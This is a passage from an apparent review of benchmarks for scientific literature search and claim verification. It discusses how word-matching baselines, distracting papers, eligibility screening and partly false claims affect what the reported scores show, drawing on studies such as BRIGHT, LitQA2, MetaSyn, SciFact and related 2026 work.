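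NV-Embed-v2 reached 41.4 when OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned about the query first. When a model writes down a likely diagnosis based on the symptoms, it supplies the word missing from the query, so even BM25 has a term to match. Much of the medical reasoning then happens before retrieval. If the diagnosis is wrong, the search will favour documents about the wrong disease.

A 2026 revision of R2MED still gives 41.4 as the best result, though both models behind it are now old. Research on BRIGHT has progressed further. Wei and colleagues list 18 benchmarks of this kind, including BRIGHT-Plus, a cleaned version of BRIGHT. They also describe newer methods that rewrite queries, add descriptions to documents in advance, or train retrievers and rerankers for reasoning, so BRIGHT's 18.3 is best read as a measure of what retrievers could do in 2024.

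### How often BM25 puts the evidence first

Test makers can measure how much word matching helps by running BM25 alone and counting how often it ranks a correct passage first. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (October 2026) reported that BM25 did so for 22.7% of 4,303 questions from QASPER, a set of readers' questions about papers on language processing.

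They also made 951 questions about Wikipedia articles and filtered them for shared wording. A question failed if it shared any four consecutive words with its evidence, or if too many of the same words appeared in both in the same order. A language model then paraphrased each question that passed, and the paraphrase had to pass the same filter. BM25 still ranked the evidence first for 36.3% of the final questions, a higher rate than for QASPER, whose questions had not been filtered for shared wording.

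One likely reason is that the filter looks for shared sequences, whereas BM25 needs only a rare word or two. The Wikipedia collection is also smaller, with 200 articles against about 1,500 papers. In QASPER, readers wrote each question about a particular paper, so a question such as "Which datasets do they use?" doesn't identify the paper. A human expert searching the whole collection would have the same trouble as BM25. A low BM25 figure therefore shows that matching words is not enough, without showing that reasoning would be enough.

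The diagnostic is more useful when it divides a test's questions into two groups. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and BM25 ranks a correct passage first for 140 of them. Call these the high-overlap questions and the other 60 the low-overlap questions. Two invented systems have the same overall accuracy:

| System | High-overlap questions correct | Low-overlap questions correct | All questions correct |
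|---|---|---|---|
| X | 126 of 140 (90%) | 14 of 60 (23%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Y | 98 of 140 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Overall accuracy *A* is an average of the accuracy on high-overlap questions, *a_H*, and on low-overlap questions, *a_L*, weighted by the share of high-overlap questions, *h*:

$$A=h\,a_H+(1-h)\,a_L$$

In this test, *h* is 0.7. If a later test had only 30% high-overlap questions and nothing else changed, X would score 43% and Y would still score 70%. Someone who saw only the overall scores from the first test would have no reason to prefer Y.

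The same equation gives a minimum for *a_L* when a benchmark publishes only *A* and *h*. Accuracy on the high-overlap questions can't exceed 100%, so:

$$a_L\geq\frac{A-h}{1-h}$$

When *A* and *h* are both 0.7, the minimum accuracy on low-overlap questions is zero, because a system could get its entire 70% from questions that BM25 had practically solved. If *h* were 0.227, as for QASPER, a system with 60% overall accuracy would have to answer at least 48% of the low-overlap questions correctly.

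A gap like X's isn't proof of a shortcut, because low-overlap questions may be harder for other reasons, such as vague wording or an obscure subject. A better comparison asks the same questions in two wordings. If X answers 126 of the 140 high-overlap questions as first written but only 70 after someone replaces the shared words with synonyms, the subject can't explain the difference. People should also try answering the reworded questions, to check that they are still clear.

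### Known ideas in disguise

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reworded whole research ideas in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, a study of the novelty check used in many automated research systems. The check compares a proposed idea with published papers and rejects the idea if someone has already done it.

Liu and colleagues took 100 papers from a 2026 machine learning conference, all released after the checkers' language model had finished training. They used a separate prompt to have the same model rewrite each paper as four proposals. The first changes only the voice, from "we did" to "we propose". The second is a thorough paraphrase. The third changes the motivation and the order, and removes the method's name. The fourth starts from a different theory, so that a hurried reader would take it for an unrelated idea. They used a model to confirm that the third and fourth versions kept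 the paper's core contribution.

Each check then compared the proposal with up to 20 papers, including the original. To measure false alarms, Liu and colleagues reran the disguised proposals with the original paper removed, and also tested 400 AI-generated ideas containing contributions that researchers later published. A good check should accept the ideas in both cases.

| Check | Caught, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Still rejected without the original (of 380) | False alarms on later-published ideas |
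|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (word matching) | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Si and colleagues' check | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 92 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 100 | 99 | 96 | 93 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 99 | 97 | 98 | 92 | 18 | 1.5% |

ARC's check, which uses no language model, caught 90 of the 100 lightly disguised ideas and none of the others. The five model-based checks in the table caught at least 92 at every level of disguise. The check by Si and colleagues scored perfectly in those columns, but it rejected almost everything, including 359 of 380 proposals tested after the original paper was removed. Of the five, only CoI-Agent and ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own method, rejected fewer than one in ten proposals in both false-alarm tests. The difference between those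 two is too small to show which is better.

The disguises had not removed the shared words, although ARC's zeros make it look as if they had. When Liu and colleagues used BM25 to rank the papers for 347 of the disguised proposals, it put the original first every time. A dense retriever did so for 87% of them.

ARC's fixed threshold explains this. ARC divides the number of keywords that two texts share by the number of different keywords in both, also compares the titles, and rejects an idea if the similarity reaches 0.25. Two texts with 40 keywords each would need to share 16 to reach 0.25 on keywords alone (16 of 64 different keywords). A paraphrase can easily score below that and still share more rare words with the original than with any of the other 19 papers. Anyone building such a test should therefore try a ranking method as well as a threshold before concluding that word matching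 can't solve it.

The small pools probably helped BM25, and they helped the other checks too. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers for 40 of the originals, the number ClaimNov caught at the hardest level fell from 35 to 28. The false-alarm rates also depend on uncertain labels. Human annotators examined 45 of the later-published ideas and judged only 28 to be new. Even among those 28, the check by Si and colleagues rejected 24, AI Scientist v1 rejected 11, ClaimNov rejected two, and CoI-Agent rejected none.

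### LitQA2 and answers outside the abstract

A test can also make matching less useful by asking about something that a paper's abstract leaves out. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, did this in LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions. Experts wrote the questions about obscure intermediate findings in recent papers. The answer had to appear in the paper's main text but not in its abstract, and ideally in no other paper. Skarlinski and colleagues dropped any question that an AI system or a person could answer from a different source.

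A system that searches only abstracts can't find these answers, but the abstract may still lead it to the right paper. A question about a particular protein in a particular cell type is likely to share those names with the paper's title. Once the system has the full text, it often needs only one passage to answer the question.

PaperQA2, which Skarlinski and colleagues designed with the help of LitQA2, answered 66.0% of the questions correctly in 2024. Biologists who had a week and internet access, and were paid for correct answers, got 67.7%. Counting only questions that were answered rather than declined, PaperQA2 was right 85.2% of the time and the biologists 73.8%.

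Multiple-choice options can help a system guess, so *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) removed them. It used the 91 questions whose source papers were available in full from Europe PMC, a free search engine for the life sciences. GPT-5.4 answered under three conditions, and a second language model graded the answers.

| Source of evidence for GPT-5.4 | Questions attempted | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|
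| None | 100% | 17.6% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 70.3% |
| Librarian | 95.6% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4's low score without sources shows that it couldn't recall most of these facts, so the questions test search. Librarian's lead over web search is about eight questions.

Librarian, which had the best result in the table, itself relies heavily on keyword matching. A capable language model turns the question into up to seven keyword queries, partly to cover different names for the same thing, such as the gene TP53 and its protein p53. Europe PMC runs the queries, BM25 ranks the paragraphs of each paper, and the model then reads the candidates and selects sentences.

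That is a good way to look up a fact, and LitQA2 measures how well systems look up facts. Skarlinski and colleagues wanted each answer to have a single source so that they could check whether a system had cited the right paper. This rule excludes questions on which several studies report results, so a system can answer every LitQA2 question correctly without deciding which of two conflicting papers to believe.

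### When exact words are the better guide

Shared words can also be the most reliable clue. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of searching a fictional company's records, made up of synthetic emails, tickets, chats and reports. They ran the same 500 questions on collections of 28 sizes, from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The smallest collection already contained all the evidence, along with 326 traps, which are documents on the right topic with the wrong version, date or decision.

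| Method | Score with 1,144 documents | Score with 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 50.5 |
| Agent that browses and searches files | 77.4 | 30.7 |
| Dense retrieval | 58.1 | 29.9 |

The score combines correctness and completeness, with a maximum of 100. The file-searching agent scored slightly higher in the smallest collection, but BM25 overtook it as the collection grew and led by almost 20 points in the largest one.

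Wang and colleagues explain that the questions contain precise terms, and that the traps are close in meaning but wrong in detail. A product name or version number separates the right document from similar ones, and a retriever that compares general meaning may miss the difference. This is nearly the reverse of BRIGHT, where hard negatives share the query's topic and the right document uses different words, so matching words is misleading.

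The result partly reflects how people phrase questions when they know the exact terms, so Wang and colleagues paraphrased about 150 of the questions. In the smallest collection, BM25 still beat dense retrieval, 63.9 to 51.8, and the file-searching agent beat both with 73.3. They tested the paraphrased questions only on collections of up to 2,254 documents, so it is unclear whether BM25 would keep its lead at full size. The dense retriever also used a small embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

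*EMBL AI Librarian* cites similar results from two other 2026 studies, in which BM25 matched or beat dense retrieval on scientific benchmarks when a capable language model wrote several keyword queries.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the agent's file-browsing tools with BM25. On a sample of 150 questions in the full collection, this raised the agent's score from 36.9 to 69.4, while BM25 without an agent scored 54.8. The agent's first search had to use the original question, so it started with the same five passages as BM25 alone. Its extra 14.6 points came from reading those passages, searching again in different words where they fell short, and opening the documents behind them.

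## Papers on the right topic that do not count as evidence

A system that no longer depends on shared words may still do little more than match the topic. Someone reviewing the evidence on a drug needs the trials that meet the review's inclusion criteria, and most papers about the drug don't. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Meta-Analysis Articles from Nature Portfolio*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can pick out the eligible trials.

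The MetaSyn dataset consists of published meta-analyses. The first version had 442, and a revision has 422, of which 86 are for testing. About 50 annotators recorded each review's question, eligibility criteria, search dates and included studies. Every system searches the same 140,585 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

### What makes a trial eligible

One of the meta-analyses is about whether adults who have recovered from major depression relapse less often if they stay on their antidepressant. Its reviewers set criteria for population, intervention, comparison, outcome and study design. In the table below, the near misses for intervention and outcome are invented, and the others come from Xie and colleagues.

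| Criterion | What the review required | A near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with major depression who recovered on an antidepressant | Patients who are still depressed, or who have bipolar disorder |
| Intervention | Continuing the same antidepressant | Switching to a different antidepressant |
| Comparison | Switching to a placebo | Two antidepressants compared, with no placebo group |
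| Outcome | Relapse during follow-up | Side effects only |
| Design | Double-blind randomised trial | Trial in which patients know what they are taking |

A paper that fails on any one row is ineligible. The reviewers included 40 trials, and Xie and colleagues matched 33 of them to PubMed records. A trial comparing two antidepressants can have the same kind of patients, the same drug and the same outcome as these 33, so neither its words nor its vector would clearly distinguish it from them.

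To collect hard negatives, Xie and colleagues searched PubMed for the title of each included study and kept similar articles that the review had not included. For a review of time-restricted eating combined with exercise, the highly ranked negatives include trial protocols, summaries of earlier research, and trials with a different eating or exercise plan.

### Where systems lose eligible studies

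Retrieval works fairly well. In the first version of the test, BM25 placed 77.0% of the included studies in its top 200 results, and an off-the-shelf dense retriever placed 86.8%. MA-Retriever, the same dense model after training on other MetaSyn reviews, reached 90.9% in the first version and 91.7% in the revision. The search tool hides the published review itself.

Selection is much weaker. The table tracks the included studies through three systems in the revision, all of which use MA-Retriever. The first gives GPT-5.4 the titles, years and abstracts of 200 papers at once. ProtoMA writes several queries and then screens the results in batches of 25. GPT-Researcher is an agent that decides what to search for.

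| System | Not retrieved | Retrieved but left out | In the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one pass | 8.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| ProtoMA | 20.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 27.7% | 42.0% | 30.3% |

The best result was 51.2%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same 200 papers as GPT-5.4.

Near misses explain almost none of the eligible studies that GPT-5.4 missed. In an experiment added in the revision, Xie and colleagues gave it only the eligible papers, and it still listed just 48.0% of them. This points to a different cause from the explanation in the paper's first version, which was that models fail to separate near misses from eligible studies. It also doesn't seem to matter who writes the criteria, because GPT-5.4 found 47.4% when it had to formulate its own.

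Most of the papers GPT-5.4 listed were right, with an average precision of 76.5%. Taking the first 19 papers in MA-Retriever's ranking without reading them would capture 52.8% of the included studies, slightly more than the best system found, but only 34.9% of those 19 papers would be right. A test that reported only recall would therefore have ranked topic matching first.

In the first version, GPT-5 had a precision of only 25.9% with the same kind of retriever. GPT-5.4 may be better at screening, but the scoring also changed. The first version treated every study cited in a report as selected, while the revision uses an explicit list of included papers.

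The main measure of synthesis is whether a report's conclusion has the same direction (positive, negative or mixed) as the published one. GPT-5.4 matched the direction for 55.8% of reviews and GPT-Researcher for 52.3%, although GPT-Researcher listed far fewer of the studies. A correct direction is therefore weak evidence that a system chose the right papers.

### How far to trust the published lists

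All of these scores use the reviewers' list as the correct answer, but two competent teams may disagree about a borderline trial. MetaSyn has one team's decisions for each review. The annotators checked that they had copied the lists accurately, which doesn't show how often a second team would have chosen the same studies. An expert would probably score below 100%, but we don't know by how much.

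The hard negatives are even less certain, because a paper can be missing from a review for reasons unrelated to the review's criteria. Xie and colleagues looked at the top 20 results for each test review and found 1,135 papers that the reviewers had not selected. Of these, 627 (55%) were published after the year the reviewers' search ended, and some may meet every criterion. When Xie and colleagues removed later papers and replaced them with papers from further down the ranking, the share of correct papers in the top 20 rose from 34.0% to 43.9%.

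Some eligible studies also have no label. In the first version's test set, the annotators could match only about two thirds of the included studies to PubMed. A system gets no credit for finding an unmatched study, even if the reviewers relied on it.

These gaps mainly affect precision. They can't explain why GPT-5.4 excluded half of the papers that reviewers included, but the lack of full text might. GPT-5.4 is given only the abstract, which may not mention how the patients recovered or what the control group took. Human reviewers who are unsure about an abstract normally keep the paper and read the rest of it. ProtoMA screens with only the first 500 characters of each abstract, less than a third of the average length.

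OpenDR, an agent that can open papers, listed only 27.2% of the included studies. But it could read at most 3,000 characters of each paper it opened, and it tended to produce short lists, so the results so far don't separate poor judgement from missing information. A fairer test would give a system the full text of the eligible papers and count how many it still rejected.

### Rerankers and lookalike passages

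A reranker could help by ranking lookalike passages lower before a language model reads them. In *SciRerankBench*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2025) tested 13 rerankers on questions that software had generated from scientific abstracts in five subjects. For each question, the reranker chose ten of 100 passages, and a language model answered from those ten.

The benchmark has three kinds of misleading context. In the noisy sets, 95 of the 100 passages come from unrelated fields. A second group mixes 90 ordinary candidates with ten passages that are similar in meaning to the question but don't contain the answer. The counterfactual sets instead add ten passages in which a language model has replaced facts such as numbers, names or causes with plausible false ones.

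Rerankers that process the question and passage together did best on the similar but irrelevant passages. Models that encode the two separately did worse, as did SPLADE, which matches weighted terms. But when Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge the reordered lists, they still found irrelevant passages near the top.

Chen and colleagues give detailed scores for two of the 13, LLM2Vec and Rearank. The table shows the percentage of the reference answer's words that appear in the language model's answer, averaged over the five subjects.

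| Passages given to the reranker | LLM2Vec | Rearank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 relevant, 95 unrelated | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary search results | 38.3 | 41.5 |
| 90 ordinary results, 10 similar but irrelevant | 38.2 | 41.5 |
| 90 ordinary results, 10 counterfactual | 39.4 | 43.0 |

The ten added lookalikes made almost no difference for these two rerankers, probably because the ordinary results are already the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question and so include many lookalikes. Scores were about three points higher with unrelated passages, but those sets also always include five relevant passages, so the gap doesn't measure the harm from lookalikes alone.

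In the benchmark, Chen and colleagues count a passage as containing the answer if it has enough of the answer's words, for example 60%. A passage that gives the answer in other words could therefore be labelled irrelevant, and a reranker that correctly ranked it first would score lower.

### The same question with and without distracting papers

A more direct way to measure the effect of distracting papers is to ask the same question with and without them. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* with a test named DeR2. PhD students wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 and listed the concepts, such as theorems and formulas, needed to answer each one. They also collected papers that explain those concepts, and others on the same topic that don't. Each question comes with an average of 6.5 papers, none of which states the answer.

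Fourteen models answered under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for all of them and for three examples.

| What the model receives with the question | Average | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Relevant and distracting papers | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
| Relevant papers only | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
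| The list of concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 72.4 |

With all the papers, the average model got 48.8% of questions wrong. The other conditions divide that loss into three parts:

$$48.8=\underbrace{24.6}_{\text{reasoning}}+\underbrace{12.5}_{\text{finding the concepts}}+\underbrace{11.7}_{\text{distracting papers}}$$

The first part is the share of questions that models got wrong even when they were given the concepts. The second is the drop when they had to find the concepts in relevant papers (75.4 to 62.9), and the third is the further drop when distracting papers were present (62.9 to 51.2). The models do not search for papers, so the second part measures reading more than retrieval.

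The effect of distracting papers varies a great deal between models. Gemini 3 Pro lost 14.6 points and Claude Opus 4.1 lost 12.0, but GPT-5.2 lost only 0.3. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better with the distracting papers than without them. All of these models are now old, and the weakness may have shrunk further since.

Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of papers than with no papers. Ying and colleagues suggest that the documents cause a model to drop a workable line of reasoning without building a new one from the evidence. That may be true, but they also shortened long texts to 30,000 characters by cutting out the middle, so some models may never have received the theorem they needed.

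The tested models also answered more than half of the questions correctly without the papers, which is surprising because the students had kept only questions that an earlier model got wrong three times in a row without the concepts. So for many of these questions, a correct answer doesn't show that a model used the papers.

### Reranking in a small literature

Test makers chose or wrote many of the distractors described so far. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a real specialist literature. It consists of 20,447 abstracts related to *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba that biologists use to study how cells move and develop. The 1,656 queries are short statements by the curators of dictyBase, a database of the amoeba's genes. For each query, the correct result is the paper that the curator cited.

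The score for each query is one divided by the rank of the cited paper, or zero if the paper is outside the top ten. The rerankers all worked on the same candidates, which came from BM25 and a dense retriever.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.593 |
| BM25 and dense retrieval, no reranker | 0.568 |
| With MiniLM-L12, a small general reranker | 0.541 |
| With BGE-m3, a larger general reranker | 0.605 |
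| With MedCPT, a reranker trained on PubMed | 0.650 |
| With BGE-Gemma, a reranker based on a language model | 0.707 |

Adding a reranker does not always improve results. MiniLM-L12 gave worse results than BM25, and BGE-m3's small lead could be due to chance. MedCPT is much smaller than BGE-m3 but did better, probably because of its biomedical training.

One query is the claim that the protein DymA localises to the phagosome and the cleavage furrow, two structures in the cell. BM25 ranked the cited paper second. MiniLM-L12 moved it down to 60th. Its top result was a paper that mentions similar structures but not DymA. Matching the exact name worked better here, as it did in the search of company records.

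The paper cited for a statement about DetA uses the name DET1, and BGE-m3 ranked that paper 39th. When Wang and colleagues added the synonym from dictyBase to the query, the paper ranked first.

The study also shows that an abstract can leave out the evidence for a claim. A language model judged whether each cited abstract supported the curator's statement. With BGE-m3, the average score was 0.802 when the abstract gave the details and 0.161 when it didn't contain enough evidence. The lower score rose to 0.385 when the system could also search the full text. For the claim that amoebae without the gene *gefE* are less sensitive to a signalling molecule called DIF, adding full-text search moved the cited paper from 54th to first.

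Curators' citations have some of the same weaknesses as reviewers' lists. A curator cites one or two papers for a statement, but other papers may support it equally well. A few statements also lose their context when software extracts them from the page.

### Finding papers that agree or disagree

A reader who has found an eligible study may next look for papers that confirm or dispute it. *SciNet* (2026) tests a similar task with queries such as which papers cite "Attention Is All You Need" positively. It warns that a similarity search may return a paper called "Attention Is Not All You Need" because the titles are similar.

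The test first checks whether each paper a system returns cites the one in the query. GPT-5 then reads the paragraph around the citation and labels it positive, negative or neutral. Experts labelled 200 of these passages, and their labels closely matched GPT-5's.

| System | Papers that cite the target | Papers that cite it with the requested sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 embedding model | 11.3% | 2.9% |
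| GPT-4o with web search | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| o3 deep research | 62.7% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini deep research | 62.9% | 17.8% |

Even for o4-mini deep research, only about 28% of the citing papers it found had the requested sentiment. Whether that is poor depends on how many citing papers would qualify. If most citations are neutral, choosing citing papers at random could score well below 28%. The check also needs a copy of each paper from the arXiv preprint server, so papers without one may have lowered the scores. All the systems in the table date from 2025.

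The sentiment of a citation is a poor guide to whether two results agree, because a trial report can praise an earlier trial's methods and then report the opposite result. *SciNet* presents relations based on citation sentiment as a way to find corroborating and conflicting studies.

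## Checking a scientific claim without checking all of it

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether given evidence supports or refutes a claim, which requires comparing the claim with the findings. On many tests, however, a system can get the right label by checking only the most obvious part of the claim, and sometimes without reading any evidence.

### SciFact

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced this task for research papers with a dataset called SciFact. It contains 1,409 expert-written claims and 5,183 abstracts, mostly from biomedicine. Each writer saw a sentence in which one paper cites another and turned it into a short claim about a single finding. The writers didn't see the cited abstract, so they couldn't copy its wording. Other annotators then read the abstract and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information.

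Papers mostly cite sources that agree with them, so this method produces few false claims. To get more, an expert wrote negated versions of existing claims and avoided giveaway words such as "not".

Each label applies to one claim paired with one abstract. Wadden and colleagues didn't try to label claims as true or false overall, because that would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

### Right answers without the evidence

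In a claim-only test, a model receives the claim but not the abstract. If it does much better than guessing, it is predicting the label from something other than the evidence. For example, the negations might have a recognisable style.

Wadden and colleagues ran this test on SciFact and found that a model trained on the claims alone did little better than guessing. It was right 44.5% of the time, while always answering "supports" would have been right for about 41% of the claims. With the evidence as well, the model was right 75.7% of the time.

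Two years later, Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on SciFact, reached the opposite conclusion in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*. Their claim-only model scored well above both random guessing and always choosing the most common label, so they concluded that the original claims probably contain clues to their labels.

The two results may differ partly because of the scoring. In their main experiments, Wright and colleagues used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. Always answering "supports" gets 41% accuracy on SciFact but a macro-F1 of only about 0.2, because its F1 is zero for the other two labels. A claim-only model can therefore look barely better than this baseline on accuracy and far better on macro-F1.

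Wright and colleagues also caution that a language model's training text may have covered the content of the claims. A model trained on text about insulin could recognise a false claim about insulin without any clue in the wording. But when they trained the model on machine-written claims and negations instead, its claim-only score on the same SciFact test claims fell close to chance, which suggests that the higher score came from wording. Prior knowledge should have helped in both cases, unless the machine-written training claims were too noisy for the model to learn how to use it.

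With current models, prior knowledge may matter much more. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 climate science claims from the ClimateCheck dataset. The model judged 69.1% correctly without evidence and 70.9% with the correct evidence, a difference of one claim. With evidence from a word-matching search, it judged only 60.0% correctly. A high score on those claims would be almost no indication that a system had used the evidence.

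One way to limit the use of prior knowledge is to test models on claims from papers published after their training ended. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025) compared such claims with older ones in materials science and found nearly identical scores, so the models probably weren't remembering particular papers. They could still have used general knowledge of the field, or clues in the wording that the older and newer claims share.

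Judging claims from memory can also be useful. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats it as a separate task, partly because it is faster than searching. But a test of systems that answer from scientific literature needs claims that the model can't settle without the papers.

The way researchers assemble a dataset can also reveal its labels. *SciTrue* (2026), which describes a winning entry in a claim verification competition, reports that the order of the items in the released data revealed their labels. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, combined SciFact with a set of clinical claims called CliniFact. All 152 contradicted claims come from SciFact, and all 1,025 claims without enough evidence come from CliniFact. Their models were not trained on this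 mixture, but a model that was could rule out one of the three labels by recognising which dataset a claim came from.

### From 5,183 abstracts to 500,000

SciFact's small collection also makes the evidence easy to find by keyword overlap. *BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) retrieved abstracts with TF-IDF, a keyword-based method related to BM25. It reached an F1 of 73.2 for finding and labelling abstracts, the best result on SciFact at the time. It did worse than its rivals at identifying the sentences that justify a label, which DeHaven and Scott attribute to the simple retrieval method.

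In *SCIFACT-OPEN*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) tested five systems developed for SciFact on 279 SciFact claims and a collection of 500,000 abstracts. F1 dropped by at least 15 points for every system, but not always for the same reason. VerT5erini, which had seen no irrelevant abstracts in training, accepted far too many as evidence, and its precision fell from 64.0% to 25.0%. The precision of MultiVerS, which had trained on 20 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, hardly changed, but its recall fell from 71.2% to 40.7%.

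The true drop is probably somewhat smaller. Annotators could not read 500,000 abstracts for each claim, so they checked only the 250 most confident predictions from each of four systems and treated everything else as irrelevant. A new system therefore loses points for finding good evidence that those four missed. When Wadden and colleagues left out the evidence that a system had itself contributed, F1 fell by about 15% for three of the four.

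The larger collection also contained many pairs in which the claim and the evidence nearly matched. Annotators compared the scope of claim and evidence in 206 pairs and found a mismatch in 91 (44%). One claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the abstract reports longer survival only for women with gynaecological cancer. A system that checked only for the words "teaching hospitals" and "better" would miss this difference in scope.

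### The most obvious part of a claim

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around such gaps. A different team, also cited as Liu and colleagues, disguised known research ideas to test novelty checks.

Their starting point is the closed-world assumption, a rule under which a checker accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it. Anything unsupported counts against the claim. For a claim with parts *C* and a collection of evidence *E*, the rule is:

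$$\text{accept if, for every } c_i\in C,\ \text{some } S_i\subseteq E \text{ establishes } c_i$$

Establishing one part may take several pieces of evidence, which together form the set *S_i*.

Salient-constraint checking is the shortcut. It applies the same test to only one part, *c*\*, the one that the evidence addresses most directly:

$$\text{accept if some single } e\in E \text{ establishes } c^*$$

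In practice, *c*\* is usually the main statement of the claim, which a reader can check in one sentence or table cell.

Suppose an invented trial of a migraine drug reports the following:

- At week 12, patients on the drug had 5 migraine days a month and those on placebo had 8.
- At week 24, patients on the drug had 8.
- The placebo group's figure did not change between weeks 12 and 24.

The table compares three claims about the trial. Each claim includes a statement about week 12, which is the most obvious part to check because the first sentence shows whether it is true.

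| Claim | Shortcut | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the drug had fewer migraine days than those on placebo at week 12, but not at week 24 | Accept | Accept |
| Patients on the drug had more migraine days than those on placebo at week 12, but not at week 24 | Reject | Reject |
| Patients on the drug had fewer migraine days than those on placebo at both week 12 and week 24 | Accept | Reject |

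The second claim resembles the false claims in most existing tests. Their makers take a true claim and change one prominent element, such as a number, a name or the direction of a trend. A model using the shortcut checks that same element, so it reaches the same verdict as a model that checks the whole claim. The two models also agree on true claims, because every part has support. A perfect score on such a test therefore can't show which method a model used.

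The third claim separates them. Its obvious part is true, but the evidence contradicts the rest. To see the contradiction, a reader has to combine all three sentences and work out that both groups had 8 migraine days at week 24. Liu and colleagues call such claims "compositionally infeasible", though "partly false" is a simpler name.

SciFact could hardly have exposed this shortcut, because its rules told writers to split any claim with two findings into two claims.

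### Building partly false claims

Liu and colleagues started with true claims from three existing datasets: NLI4CT (clinical trial reports), SciTab (tables in computer science papers) and SciVer (charts). For each claim, GPT-5-mini wrote a graph of statements in three layers. The first layer has five observations, which are facts copied directly from the source. The second has three context statements, each combining at least two observations, and the third has three interpretations, each combining at least two context statements.

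GPT-5-mini then altered one statement in the upper two layers and wrote a false claim based on it. The observations stayed the same, so each fact in the claim should still match the source.

In one example, from a breast cancer trial, the observations include the cancer type, the minimum tumour size and the rule that only Japanese women could take part. The altered context statement opens the trial to women of any nationality, and the final claim is that women with the right tumours are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background".

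That claim is false, but a single line of the source refutes it. GPT-5-mini's instructions called for claims that a reader could refute only by combining evidence. The example therefore tests whether a model checks every part of a claim, but not whether it can combine facts.

An example from SciTab has a different problem. It relies on the altered statement that a method called TVmax consistently achieves the highest accuracy in all settings. In the source table, TVmax has the highest overall score in both settings where the researchers tried it, but the remaining setting has no TVmax result. The table therefore neither supports nor contradicts the statement. A model that accepted a claim based on this statement would break the closed-world rule, but a reasonable reader might accept the claim too.

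One of the paper's authors checked all the generated claims and kept 203 on clinical trials, 200 on tables and 180 on charts. This person could see which statement GPT-5-mini had altered, which makes it easier to find the intended error and to accept ambiguous cases. A second annotator who saw only the source and the claim would have made the check stronger.

### How often models accept them

The table shows the percentage of false claims that each of five of the eight commercial models rejected. Each cell lists the figure for ordinary false claims first, then the figure for partly false ones.

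| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |

All eight models did worse on the partly false claims in all three datasets. Gemini 3.0 Flash lost 12.7, 15.0 and 26.7 points. On clinical trials, the drops ran from 5.4 to 14.2 points according to the paper's table, though its text gives a lower range.

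With about 200 claims of each kind, the smallest drops could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's two-point drop on tables, for example, amounts to four claims. The larger drops and the overall pattern are well beyond chance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that salient-constraint checking is the models' default. The numbers suggest something weaker, because a model that always used the shortcut would accept every partly false claim. Suppose a model uses the shortcut on a share *s* of claims and otherwise does a full check that works as well as it does on ordinary false claims. If *r_o* is its rejection rate for ordinary false claims and *r_p* its rate for partly false ones, then:

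$$r_p=(1-s)\,r_o \quad\text{so}\quad s=1-\frac{r_p}{r_o}$$

*s* is about 31% for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts and about 2% for GPT-5.4 on tables. These figures are based on the assumption that the shortcut caused the whole drop, but partly false claims may also be harder to check. All of these models are now old.

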